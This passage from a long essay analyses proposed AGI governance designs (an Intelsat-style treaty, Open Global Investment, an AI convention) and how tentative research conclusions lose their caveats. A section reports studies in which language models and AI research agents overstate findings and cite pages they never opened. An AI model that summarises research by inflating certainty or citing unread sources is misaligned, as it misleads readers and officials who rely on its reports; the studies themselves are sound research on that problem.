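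The founders' agreement would still restrain it. That condition appears in the table explaining the proposal but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The treaty also omits two physical safeguards from the table, both meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it had built AGI. One is a set of kill switches that would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. The other is a plan to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. A diplomat who worked only from the treaty could end up with a project controlled by one country, which the third criterion was meant to prevent.

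This may be only a slip in a note that MacAskill describes as work in progress. It is still a good argument for detail, because a proposal that promised only "broad agreement on important decisions" could have the same gap and nobody could find it.

The original Intelsat had a rule that would fix this problem. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members. The rule counted those votes separately, so a larger American share could not replace them.

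Working through the provisions reveals other problems. Members may not train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (a count of the calculations used in training) unless the organisation approves and checks that the model can't automate much AI research. The organisation may change this threshold as technology improves, but such a change isn't on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently make it alone. Somebody also has to pay for the equity that countries in good standing receive free. If the other shareholders cover it in proportion to their holdings, the United States pays about 58 per cent of the costs for 52 per cent of the equity.

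MacAskill thinks the United States might well reject the kill switches, so he offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips. Other blueprints could also include a fallback for the provision most likely to fail, so that negotiators who reject it have something to put in its place.

### Interim treaties

The draft treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement, and definitive arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. This idea also comes from Intelsat, where it worked.

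In 1964 the United States wanted an agreement quickly, and got one that gave it 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. In return it promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, which it expected to be less favourable. These took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. They also included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the 1964 agreement had not allowed.

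Forethought reports that the interim agreements required the American government to convene the renegotiation talks and Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives. They also set conditions for the outcome, including that every party should be able to contribute to policy. The governing committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the first conference opened two months later. Delegates appointed a committee to narrow down the proposals and eventually built a text around a compromise from Japan and Australia. They agreed on the text in May 1971, and two-thirds of the members had signed by the end of 1972.

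MacAskill's clause has a deadline, but it doesn't specify who would convene the talks, require a report on alternatives or include a plan in case the talks fail. If they fail, the interim rules would presumably continue, which would suit the country that gains most from them. Members can also amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote, so if the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could postpone the deadline on its own.

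The timing is a more serious problem. During the Intelsat talks, the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, but after AGI it might not need other countries at all. The treaty also defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. AI could transform research and warfare well before it meets that definition, which is when the five years would begin.

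The other founders have the most bargaining power while they can still withhold something, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. A stronger clause would start the talks earlier, perhaps when AI systems do most AI research. It would also penalise the country that benefits from delay if no new agreement was ready in time. For example, the American vote could fall automatically to 40 per cent, so that the United States would lose its majority but could still block major decisions. The United States might not sign such a clause, and feasibility is the first of MacAskill's criteria.

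The United States also has a mixed record of keeping promises to its partners. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb worked, Congress ended that cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946. AGI would probably resemble the bomb more than a telephone satellite, so Intelsat's success is only weak evidence that a winner would keep its promises.

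### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's alternative to a treaty relies on property rights. In his model, companies build AGI, and people and governments anywhere may buy shares in those companies. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. He describes this as roughly the current system with improvements.

His most detailed version has a single American company, AGI Corp. A foreign country might be able to own up to 20 per cent, and the company would spread its data centres across several countries. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. Powerful people everywhere would lose money if anyone seized the company, so they would have a reason to defend it.

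Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same share to 1 when one person has everything. The government project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while world share ownership probably scores 0.90 to 0.92.

The details of AGI Corp weaken this comparison. To illustrate how ownership and control might differ, Bostrom gives one class of shares one vote each and another class, which might go to a few key parties, 1,000 votes each. If the second class made up 1 per cent of all shares and the first class the rest, the second would carry 91 per cent of the votes. Ownership could then be as widespread as on today's stock markets while a handful of people ran the company. Although Bostrom says that the numbers are only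 illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too, his Gini figures measure only the ownership of shares and leave out control of the company.

An appendix compares the model with three others:

| Rival model | What Bostrom counts against it | What he grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (one government runs everything) | Shuts out other countries, may concentrate power, needs massive public funding | No advantage listed |
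| CERN (governments share a laboratory, as European physicists do) | Public funding, slow to set up, hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries | Fairer between countries, perhaps more acceptable to great powers |
| Intelsat (governments hold shares in a joint enterprise) | Slow treaty talks, public funding, less attractive to AI companies | More legitimate, and partners may avoid American tax on their profits |

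None of these models, including Bostrom's own, would stop rival projects by itself. Each would need further agreements or pressure to do that.

### An option or a campaign?

In a preamble for the forum LessWrong, Bostrom writes that he does not have very high conviction in the model and developed it so that people could compare it with others. He takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. He also says the model is mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and that people may need something quite different after that. All this is consistent with offering the model as an option.

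The comparison is less even-handed. Bostrom describes the appendix as brief and tentative remarks on some of the benefits of his model, and all seven points about the Manhattan Project favour the model. The paper includes a 12-part specification for AGI Corp but none for its rivals. Bostrom also says that anyone who favours the model should perhaps concentrate on resisting changes such as nationalisation. Someone who reads only the main text will probably take it for mild and candid advocacy. The first version, which Bostrom published on 10 July 2025, doesn't have the preamble.

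By the end of August the paper had reached version 1.11. One change added a caveat that calling the model an "ideal type" doesn't necessarily mean it is the best one. A larger change added an appendix arguing for the model. In it, Bostrom writes that Congress can override a treaty simply by passing a later law, whereas the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners. He lists exceptions, such as the losses of Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War and the freezing of foreign assets in security crises. These exceptions matter because the arrival of AGI could easily be treated as a security crisis.

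Numbering the versions of a blueprint helps readers tell whether their copy is current. Bostrom's *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式* (2025), a Chinese translation from October 2025, states that it follows version 1.10, so its readers can check whether the English has changed since. A short list of changes at the top of each version would save them from having to compare the texts.

Several readers criticised the model on LessWrong. Wei Dai said he had refused an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion because he didn't want to add to the danger from AI. He objected that the model would legitimise the enormous gains of founders and early investors who had made the opposite choice. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who followed the existing rules, but that governments could still redistribute some of it, for instance with an extra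 10 per cent tax on incomes above a trillion dollars.

Another commenter thought the paper said too little about why people dislike the present system, in which the profit motive can push companies to act against the public interest. Bostrom answered that government officials also abuse their positions. He thinks his model has an advantage because both the company and the government could stop a dangerous project. Someone else doubted that the model could work in China, where investors have less legal protection. Bostrom said this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable.

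Another critic wanted nobody to build AGI until it is safe. Bostrom accepted that his model was not for people who want to stop, because the paper compares ways of building AGI and doesn't cover whether to build it. That is a fair limit for a paper, but a government that took its list of options from the paper would miss the option of stopping.

The model's biggest weakness, which none of these criticisms addresses, is that it would be hard to replace. It protects AGI Corp by making a takeover as difficult and costly as the law allows, and the same protections would obstruct a later government that had a better plan. The model is meant for an intermediate period, but nothing in it ends that period. By the time a government wanted to change the model, shareholders all over the world would expect compensation.

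One fix would be to sell shares that lose their votes at a stated point but keep their claim on profits. Buyers would know this from the start, so nobody could call it expropriation. But they would probably pay less for the shares, and rival countries would find them less reassuring. MacAskill's treaty would end in a few years, which makes it easier to replace but gives the partners less to rely on.

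### A convention instead of an answer

MacAskill's other design leaves the substance almost entirely open. His note for Forethought proposes an international convention at the start of the intelligence explosion. Experts would first define a threshold, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data as guidelines, and a panel would decide when the world had crossed it. The United States would promise to pause development of the most advanced AI for one month once the threshold was crossed, and to host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from acts such as stealing model weights.

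The threshold has to come before AI is dangerous enough to take over, and while other countries still have some leverage over the leader. It must also be late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be near, and for AI systems to help the delegates think. During the month, the delegates would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation, including limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings.

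A plan like this gives few answers that could become outdated. If philosophers learn something about digital minds before the threshold, the delegates can use it without anyone having to repeal a treaty. But the procedure also distributes power. MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions with input from the other countries, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter. He would consider giving the others more power, but thinks this would make the plan much less feasible.

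MacAskill answers a long series of objections in the note. One is that the United States would have little reason to pause when it could take everything by continuing. He replies that a pause would make theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that national leaders may be nervous about an explosion that could sweep them aside too. Another is that the resulting treaties would have no force once one country had all the power. He suggests that the United States might keep them anyway, or that the delegates could agree to continue AI development through an international project. He admits that the plan works only if the explosion takes months or a few years and the leader is more than a month ahead.

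The objection he finds most compelling is that the plan leaves these matters to later negotiators, when the effort spent on arranging a convention could go into regulating them now. He answers that those negotiators would have better AI advice and a clearer idea of what was coming, and that more people would take it seriously by then. Setting a future date would also encourage preparation, just as most of a new constitution is often drafted before the convention meets.

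This is a good answer for questions that may become clearer with time, such as which digital minds can suffer, but it is less convincing for dividing resources in space. Moorhouse argued for early deals on the grounds that countries will share only while nobody knows who will win. By the time of the convention, the United States would probably know it was ahead.

The comparison with constitutions also shows how much the plan depends on earlier work. Intelsat's delegates needed more than two years to agree on a text about satellites. A convention with one month to cover nine or ten subjects could do little more than choose between drafts that others had already written. If nobody has written those drafts, the charge that the plan passes the buck is correct.

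A reader commented under the note that it doesn't say what happens if there is no intelligence explosion. Governments might wait for a threshold that never comes and neglect the dangers of ordinary AI progress. Or AI might pass some benchmark and trigger the convention when no explosion is under way. Meeting needlessly would waste a month and some credibility, but waiting could waste years. A fixed deadline would limit the wait by having the convention meet in, say, 2032 if the panel had not called it sooner. MacAskill's treaty has a similar backstop in 2045.

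### Building in the means of replacement

An author can make a design easier to replace by marking which parts are essential and which are guesses. For Intelsat for AGI, the result might look like this:

| Part | Status | Reason for it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short monopoly on AGI | Core | Leaves room to slow down | None without a different aim |
| No single country controls superintelligence | Core | Reduces the risk of dictatorship | None without a different aim |
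| 52 per cent for the United States | Guess | It might not accept less | A smaller share, or the same share with a fixed number of votes from others |
| The nine founders | Guess | Intelligence ties and chip supply | Add Taiwan or China |
| Kill switches | Guess | Guard against an American seizure | Each founder owns some of the chips |
| Five years after AGI, or 2045 | Guess | None given | An earlier event, with a penalty for delay |

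The first two rows follow MacAskill's own statement about where most of the benefit lies, and the others are an interpretation. The table was easy to make because the note gives a reason for every part of the treaty except the deadline, which is the part that makes the whole treaty replaceable.

A second practice is to publish a rival design in equal detail, most easily by reversing a single assumption. China is not a founder in MacAskill's version because he presumes that the United States would refuse. A rival version could make China a founder and rework the voting shares, the location of the data centres and the protection of secrets. Readers would see how much of the treaty depends on that presumption, and they would be less likely to treat 52 per cent as a natural figure if the rival version had a different one.

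An author who dislikes the rival blueprint may write it badly, perhaps without noticing, so it is better to have someone who believes in it write it. Bostrom and MacAskill could each write the rival to the other's blueprint. Bostrom's paper already discusses the Intelsat model, but mostly as it worked for satellites, because MacAskill had not yet published his treaty. If each answered the same questions about funding, secrecy, a breach by the host country and the eventual handover, a government could compare two finished designs.

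Every blueprint also needs a review clause, and the history of Intelsat suggests what to put in it. The clause should specify who calls the meeting, who reports on the alternatives beforehand, and what happens if the talks fail. It should not let the parties that gain from the existing rules postpone the review on their own. An author can likewise give the paper itself a date after which readers should no longer treat it as the author's view unless a new version has appeared.

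### Signs that a blueprint is failing

The first sign is that the text people are likely to copy is weaker than the explanation around it, as with the safeguards missing from MacAskill's treaty. An author can test for this by giving a colleague only the legal text and asking who would control the project. If the answer surprises the author, the text needs correcting before anyone else sees it.

Another sign is that other people start to describe the design more firmly than its author did. An online catalogue's abstract for MacAskill's *Idea* (2026), the note on the convention, begins with the claim that "an immediate governance framework is needed". The note itself is a high-level sketch, and its main argument is that governments should settle much of the substance later.

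It is also a bad sign if critics and supporters argue mainly over a number the author guessed. People debating whether the United States should have 52 or 48 per cent have already accepted that votes should follow equity. The author can interrupt that debate by publishing a version with a different voting rule.

The last sign is that nobody is maintaining the design. MacAskill says he doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research, so the treaty may keep its faulty voting rule for years, and an official in a hurry could still use the draft. Before moving on to other work, an author should at least correct the known errors and mark the draft as unmaintained, preferably in the treaty text itself.

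## How tentative conclusions lose their caveats

Before an official acts on a tentative conclusion, another researcher has usually cited it, a press officer or an AI model has summarised it, a journalist has reported the summary, and somebody has written a briefing note. Researchers have measured how much caution is lost at several of these steps, mostly in biomedicine. In two well-known cases from climate research, one of several mapped options became the default. None of the studies described here measured the loss of caution in writing about governance after AGI.

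The medical evidence may transfer imperfectly to governance proposals, which could be more or less prone to the same problem. If a medical claim loses its caveats, somebody can still repeat the experiment and show that the claim is false, but no experiment could refute a proposal to divide space by GDP. On the other hand, many countries would lose from such a division and would say so, whereas hardly anyone has an interest in attacking a claim about muscle fibres.

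### From hypothesis to fact by citation

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one medical claim through the papers that repeated it. The claim is that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped all 675 citations between them.

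Ten of the papers reported experiments directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to this evidence, although nobody published a rebuttal of the other six.

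Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636. Much of this growth involved articles that contained no data on the question. Greenberg traced every chain of citations and found that 95 per cent passed through four review articles by a single research group. A newcomer could have checked five recent papers and found that they all agreed, even though all five relied on the same source.

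A narrower claim, about timing, became more certain as people cited it. The original laboratory had written that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited this to support stating, without qualification, that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. He found the claim about timing in 27 papers, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations to support it. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

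He also followed the main claim into grant proposals, which are official documents but not policies. He asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 proposals it had funded, and it released nine. Eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported statements as fact, and some used those statements to justify the proposed research.

Greenberg studied only one claim, which he had not chosen at random, so his figures don't show how often this happens. He classified the statements himself, and a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. He did not test whether the claim was true, but he did test how much its standing depended on selective citation. In a simulation, he added an acknowledgement of the contrary evidence available at the time to every supportive statement. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network.

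The same method has produced a similar result elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* covers 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors mostly cited one another, while an article that questioned whether the operation works received two citations.

### From the paper to the newspaper

Journalists are often blamed for exaggerating research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked where the exaggeration starts. They compared each of 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific paper it announced and any news stories that followed, 668 in all.

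They checked whether a text gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, described a correlation as a cause, or applied a result from animals or cells to people. The table shows how often each change occurred.

| Change from the paper | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
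| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but far more often it was already in the press releases from the researchers' universities. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since an exciting result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. It also measured exaggeration against the papers, some of which probably overstated their own results.

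Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57 per cent of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, against 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. If anything, releases with a caveat about cause got slightly more coverage than those without, but few had one. Press offices may also have responded to the criticism. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the rate of causal overstatement fell from 28 per cent in 2014 to 13 per cent in 2015, after the widely publicised British study. The samples were small, so the fall may mean little.

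Most research on governance after AGI never gets a university press release. The closest equivalents are the abstract, the forum summary and the podcast interview, and the author usually produces all three. If the British pattern holds, much of the loss of caveats happens at this stage, while the author can still prevent it.

### Summaries by language models

Many readers now get research through language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which came from leading scientific and medical journals. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if the model dropped a quantity ("75 per cent of patients" became "patients"), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a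 finding into a recommendation.

The models' summaries were about twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain a broad conclusion. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. Asking for accuracy did not help overall. DeepSeek's summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained 26 more broad conclusions than the abstracts did after a plain request, and 67 more when it was told to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, while newer models from other companies tended to do worse than older ones.

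This is a strict test, because a broader conclusion can be justified. Doctors, for example, want to know whether a drug works now, not only whether it worked in one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether the new wording departed from the text, not whether the evidence supported it.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by asking them to rewrite single sentences. Another AI model then judged whether the result sounded more or less certain. In one task, the models rewrote 397 scientific findings as newspaper sentences. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 50 per cent and lowered that of 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 32 per cent and lowered 24. GPT-5.4 did the opposite, raising only 15 per cent and lowering 31. When people wrote the news sentences, 24 per cent changed in either direction, but the comparison is rough because journalists choose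 their material and angle freely.

The results were more one-sided for whole abstracts than for single sentences. Five models, most of them smaller, changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues did not check this part of their method against human judgement as thoroughly as the part that used single sentences.

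They also had models repeatedly rewrite their own output, as might happen if an AI system drafts a briefing from another system's summary. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. In scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. An instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40 per cent of the sentences still changed.

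*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested a task closer to what a policy adviser might delegate, in which AI research agents search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, an AI model collected the evidence for and against it from all the documents the report cited, and a judge model scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On the largest set of questions, 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with just over half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's.

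These shares may be too high, because a human reader agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement. But every system overstated some findings, and part of the explanation is that systems cited pages they had not opened. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2 per cent of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19 per cent. Authors often put their doubts deep in the text, where a system that has not opened the page may miss them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on papers from a few journals and found that, in some fields, the model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion.

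The main result of 2025 therefore still holds for most newer models, though a model can also make text too cautious, as GPT-5.4 did. Claude models did best in 2025, but in the October 2026 test they overstated about twice as many conclusions as OpenAI's models did. Each study measured something different, so they can't show whether models in general are improving. By contrast, a small study, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, found that models and specialists summarised guidance on knee rehabilitation about equally well, but the researchers warn that they had too few summaries to prove equivalence.

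### How a worst case became business as usual

The IPCC's 2014 climate assessment used four main scenarios, called Representative Concentration Pathways, each a possible course for greenhouse gases until 2100. Researchers developed the highest, RCP8.5, as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021).

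The label "business as usual" has two meanings, so using it for RCP8.5 was not simply a mistake. Modellers can use it to mean a world without climate policy, and Legal Planet's *How Hot Will Things Get?* (2020) explains that RCP8.5 assumes little or no effort to control emissions. Almost everyone else takes it to mean what will probably happen. But even without climate policy, the world could burn much less coal than RCP8.5 assumes if other energy becomes cheap. Someone who moved from the first meaning to the second would therefore treat an extreme case as a forecast, even though the label stayed the same.

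Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. A baseline matters because people measure a policy against it. Measures that would hold warming to 2.5°C avoid 2.5 degrees of warming if the baseline is 5°C, but only half a degree if it is 3°C. An exaggerated baseline can also discourage people. Scientific American reported the concern that it could make the goals of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are.

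Several climate scientists defended the scenario or played down the problem. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, accused the critics of misleading people themselves. He linked their article to an earlier one in which Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, whereas the range typically cited from IPCC projections was 3 to 5°C. So the two sides disagreed about how much warming was likely as well as about the label "business as usual". Other defenders argued that total emissions had followed RCP8.5 closely. The critics replied that lower scenarios from a newer set fitted near-term emissions much better.

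RCP8.5 is also worth studying even if it is unlikely. An engineer designing a dam, for example, wants to know what a very bad case would do to it. This justifies keeping the scenario, but not calling it the expected outcome.

Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much. He mentioned that the last IPCC report had already suggested dropping it. Many users of the scenarios kept using the term anyway. Even Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, an article about the criticism, told readers that RCP8.5 was meant to show policymakers a "business as usual" world.

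### Carbon removal as an unchosen plan

The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions did not recommend any of its pathways, but most of those that kept warming below 2°C relied on later removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy and store the resulting carbon dioxide underground, which nobody had done at anything close to the necessary scale.

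The assumption came largely from how the models work. They calculate the cheapest way to reach a target, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $100 spent in 50 years counts as about $9 today, so removing carbon in 2070 can look cheaper than avoiding the emissions now, even if it costs several times as much. Carbon removal could therefore enter the pathways without anyone arguing that the world should depend on it.

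Many people then cited the pathways to show that the Paris goals were feasible if leaders had the will, but far fewer knew that the pathways relied on carbon removal. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, argue that pathways have a "world-making" power because they can make the world more like the one they describe and create new political realities. One worry is that governments will put off expensive emissions cuts because they expect a later generation to remove the carbon. If the technology then fails, that generation will bear the warming as well as the cost.

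Defenders of the pathways answer that a scenario shows what meeting a target would require, not that the world will meet it. They can add that leaving out carbon removal would hide a real option, and that some emissions, such as those from farming, may be impossible to eliminate. Both replies are reasonable. A pathway that needs vast amounts of carbon removal is useful evidence of how hard the target has become. But readers learn this only if they check the assumptions, which politicians who want to announce a target have little reason to do.

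RCP8.5 and carbon removal show that mapping options doesn't by itself prevent tentative conclusions from hardening. Readers who distrusted RCP8.5 could choose another scenario, but those who distrusted carbon removal had much less choice, because most of the ambitious pathways depended on it. An option map of rules for space could have the same fault as the carbon removal pathways if every rule on it relied on, say, AI systems that can detect any launch, since readers could choose among the rules but couldn't avoid that assumption.

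The cases are well known because critics objected, so they aren't evidence of how often a map produces a default. But they do show that the worked decision rule was too favorable to maps, because it relied on the assumption that a map displaces nothing.

### Four mechanisms

People can drop qualifiers without bad intent, because a summary has less room than a paper. If a briefing note on the temporary halt to missions beyond the Solar System leaves out the word "temporary", a pause meant to allow time for thought reads as a permanent ban. This is the best-documented mechanism, and the easiest to detect, because anyone can compare the note with the original. The studies of press releases and AI summaries measured wording, though, and readers don't necessarily believe a bolder claim.

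An option can also become the default with all its caveats intact, because it is the only one that somebody has worked out. An official who needs an AGI treaty quickly may accept every warning MacAskill attached to his draft and still copy his voting shares, because she would otherwise have to invent her own. Warnings do little to prevent this, and neither does a map that describes one option in full and the others in a paragraph each. A list of open questions is much safer, since it contains nothing to copy. None of the studies of citations, press releases or AI summaries tested this mechanism, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense and the climate examples.

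Repetition makes an idea look well supported even to people who never compare the options. Greenberg's network is the clearest example, but a claim can spread without even a weak original study behind it. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"* concerns a network of claims about how many physicians die by suicide, in which the researchers could not find any primary source. A proposal about the post-AGI order might appear in a research note, a forum copy, a podcast and ten AI-written summaries, all based on one person's guess. Critics can add to the repetition because they have to restate the proposal to attack it. Support is better judged by how many people worked out the answer independently, which in this field may often be one.

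Finally, many users need a single number or plan. An engineer can build a dam to only one height, and a minister has to put one text before parliament. People under this pressure can drop caveats they have read, even when the map describes its options in equal detail. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that AI research agents, too, overstated more when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the agents tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice.

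Suppose a minister picks GDP shares as the basis for a space treaty because the talks end on Friday. Somebody has to decide in the end, and she may know that she chose under pressure. The choice starts to harden later, when the next ministry finds GDP shares in the file and assumes that somebody had a better reason for choosing them.

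## Presenting tentative conclusions

A minister who finds GDP shares in an old file is less likely to mistake them for a settled principle if the sentence that gives them also includes how sure its author was and what would change the answer. Authors often put that information elsewhere. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, for example, put it in the opening paragraph of a paper on digital minds, and some readers lost sight of it.

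### The Propositions paper

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list well over a hundred short claims about how humans and digital minds might live together in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They say at the start that they offer these claims "very tentatively", as ideas that seem plausible to them, and are not ready to endorse them confidently or "officially". They repeat in the last bullet point that they don't intend to lay down firm dogmas.

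Many of the bullets in between have no qualifier. For example, the thesis that a mind could run on silicon as well as on neurons "is true", and superintelligent digital minds "should be brought into existence". Others are more careful: dogs and crows are "more likely than not" conscious, and it is "not obvious" whether present AI systems are. Because the opening warning applies equally to all of them, a reader can't tell whether Bostrom and Shulman are surer of the unqualified ones or just didn't add a qualifier.

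A single bullet quoted alone can also misrepresent their position. A campaigner for new laws could quote the statement that AI reproduction must be regulated so that nobody creates minds with bad lives, while an opponent could quote the statement that it is premature to ask for government regulation. The two are compatible because the first is about a future in which companies mass-produce digital minds and the second is about the time of writing, but someone who sees only one of them can't know this.

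The paper has circulated as a draft for six years. Bostrom and Shulman wrote the first version in 2020 and reached version 1.21 in 2023. According to that version's heading, the paper was to be published in a Cambridge journal in 2025, but in August 2026 Bostrom's website still listed it as forthcoming. In his one-line summary there, Bostrom writes that it "makes a load of specific claims that begin to stake out a position", and doesn't mention that the claims are tentative. In the audio edition of draft 1.10, Bostrom and Shulman (2022), the disclaimer is a separate 31-second chapter, so anyone who starts at the chapter on AI interests misses it.

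A critic on the forum LessWrong wrote the most substantial response, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*. The critic liked the project but found the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if Bostrom and Shulman had adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts no longer work. The critic argues that people have ideas such as consent and exploitation because evolution gave them needs that make them resent a master, whereas developers choose an AI's needs. The critic imagines AI systems trained to campaign for a candidate, which go on posting after he has lost. They desperately want to do this work, which nobody forced on them and nobody wants any more, and being silenced might feel to them like being unable to breathe.

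This criticism concerns the paper's substance, so no disclaimer could have answered it. But the format may have made the list look more like a declaration than Bostrom and Shulman intended. Bostrom replied in the comments that the paper was "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". They had got bogged down and published their working outline instead, which he said was not really optimised for anybody. A book would have given the argument for each claim. The paper doesn't mention the book, so someone who reads only the PDF may mistake an outline's clipped style for confidence.

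*Overreading the Future* (2024), a post on an Emory University blog, shows how a more casual reader understood the paper. The blogger thought it suggested giving AI systems rights much like human ones, and complained that it called for action without offering concrete solutions. The post quotes a list of ways advanced AI could be used to alter minds, but omits the possible safeguards that Bostrom and Shulman list next, as well as the disclaimer. The blogger still called the whole subject highly hypothetical, and so did not treat the propositions as facts.

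An online bibliography's entry for Bostrom and Shulman (2020) has an AI-written abstract. According to this abstract, they "propose protections" for AI systems and expect these systems to have the moral status of many animals "soon", but the 2023 text gives no date.

### Confidence in words or numbers

Bostrom and Shulman could have stated their confidence in each major claim separately. This would have distinguished the claims they were prepared to defend from the ones they were only trying out. Doing so takes more work, and an author has to choose whether to express confidence in words or numbers.

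Mogensen and colleagues express their confidence in words, as when they call it "probable" that people will treat at least some digital minds as mere tools. One reader could take this to mean 55 per cent and another 90. Juanchich (2020) reports an even wider range for "unlikely", which some people take to mean a 5 per cent chance and others a 50 per cent chance.

The IPCC tried to solve this problem by giving seven such terms fixed meanings. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the terms on people in 24 countries. "Very likely" officially means a chance above 90 per cent, but according to Fordham Now, his university's news site, the vast majority took it to mean about 70 per cent. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27 per cent of people understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, and 40 per cent did when they also saw the numbers.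 In an earlier experiment, readers misjudged the terms even with the official definitions available, so a key in an appendix is not enough. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each term and to let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example "Likely (65%–75%)".

Numbers therefore help, but most people still misunderstood the meaning. They also tended to overestimate low probabilities. An author who thinks a speculative design has a 10 per cent chance of working, and calls success "very unlikely", may leave readers more hopeful than she is.

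The choice of words can affect what people believe about the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, some participants read that a climate outcome was "unlikely" and others that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups put the chance at around 20 per cent, but 48 per cent of those who read "unlikely" thought that the scientist making the forecast disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent of those who read "a small possibility". In a later experiment, people inferred more agreement from a range of 10 to 33 per cent than from "unlikely".

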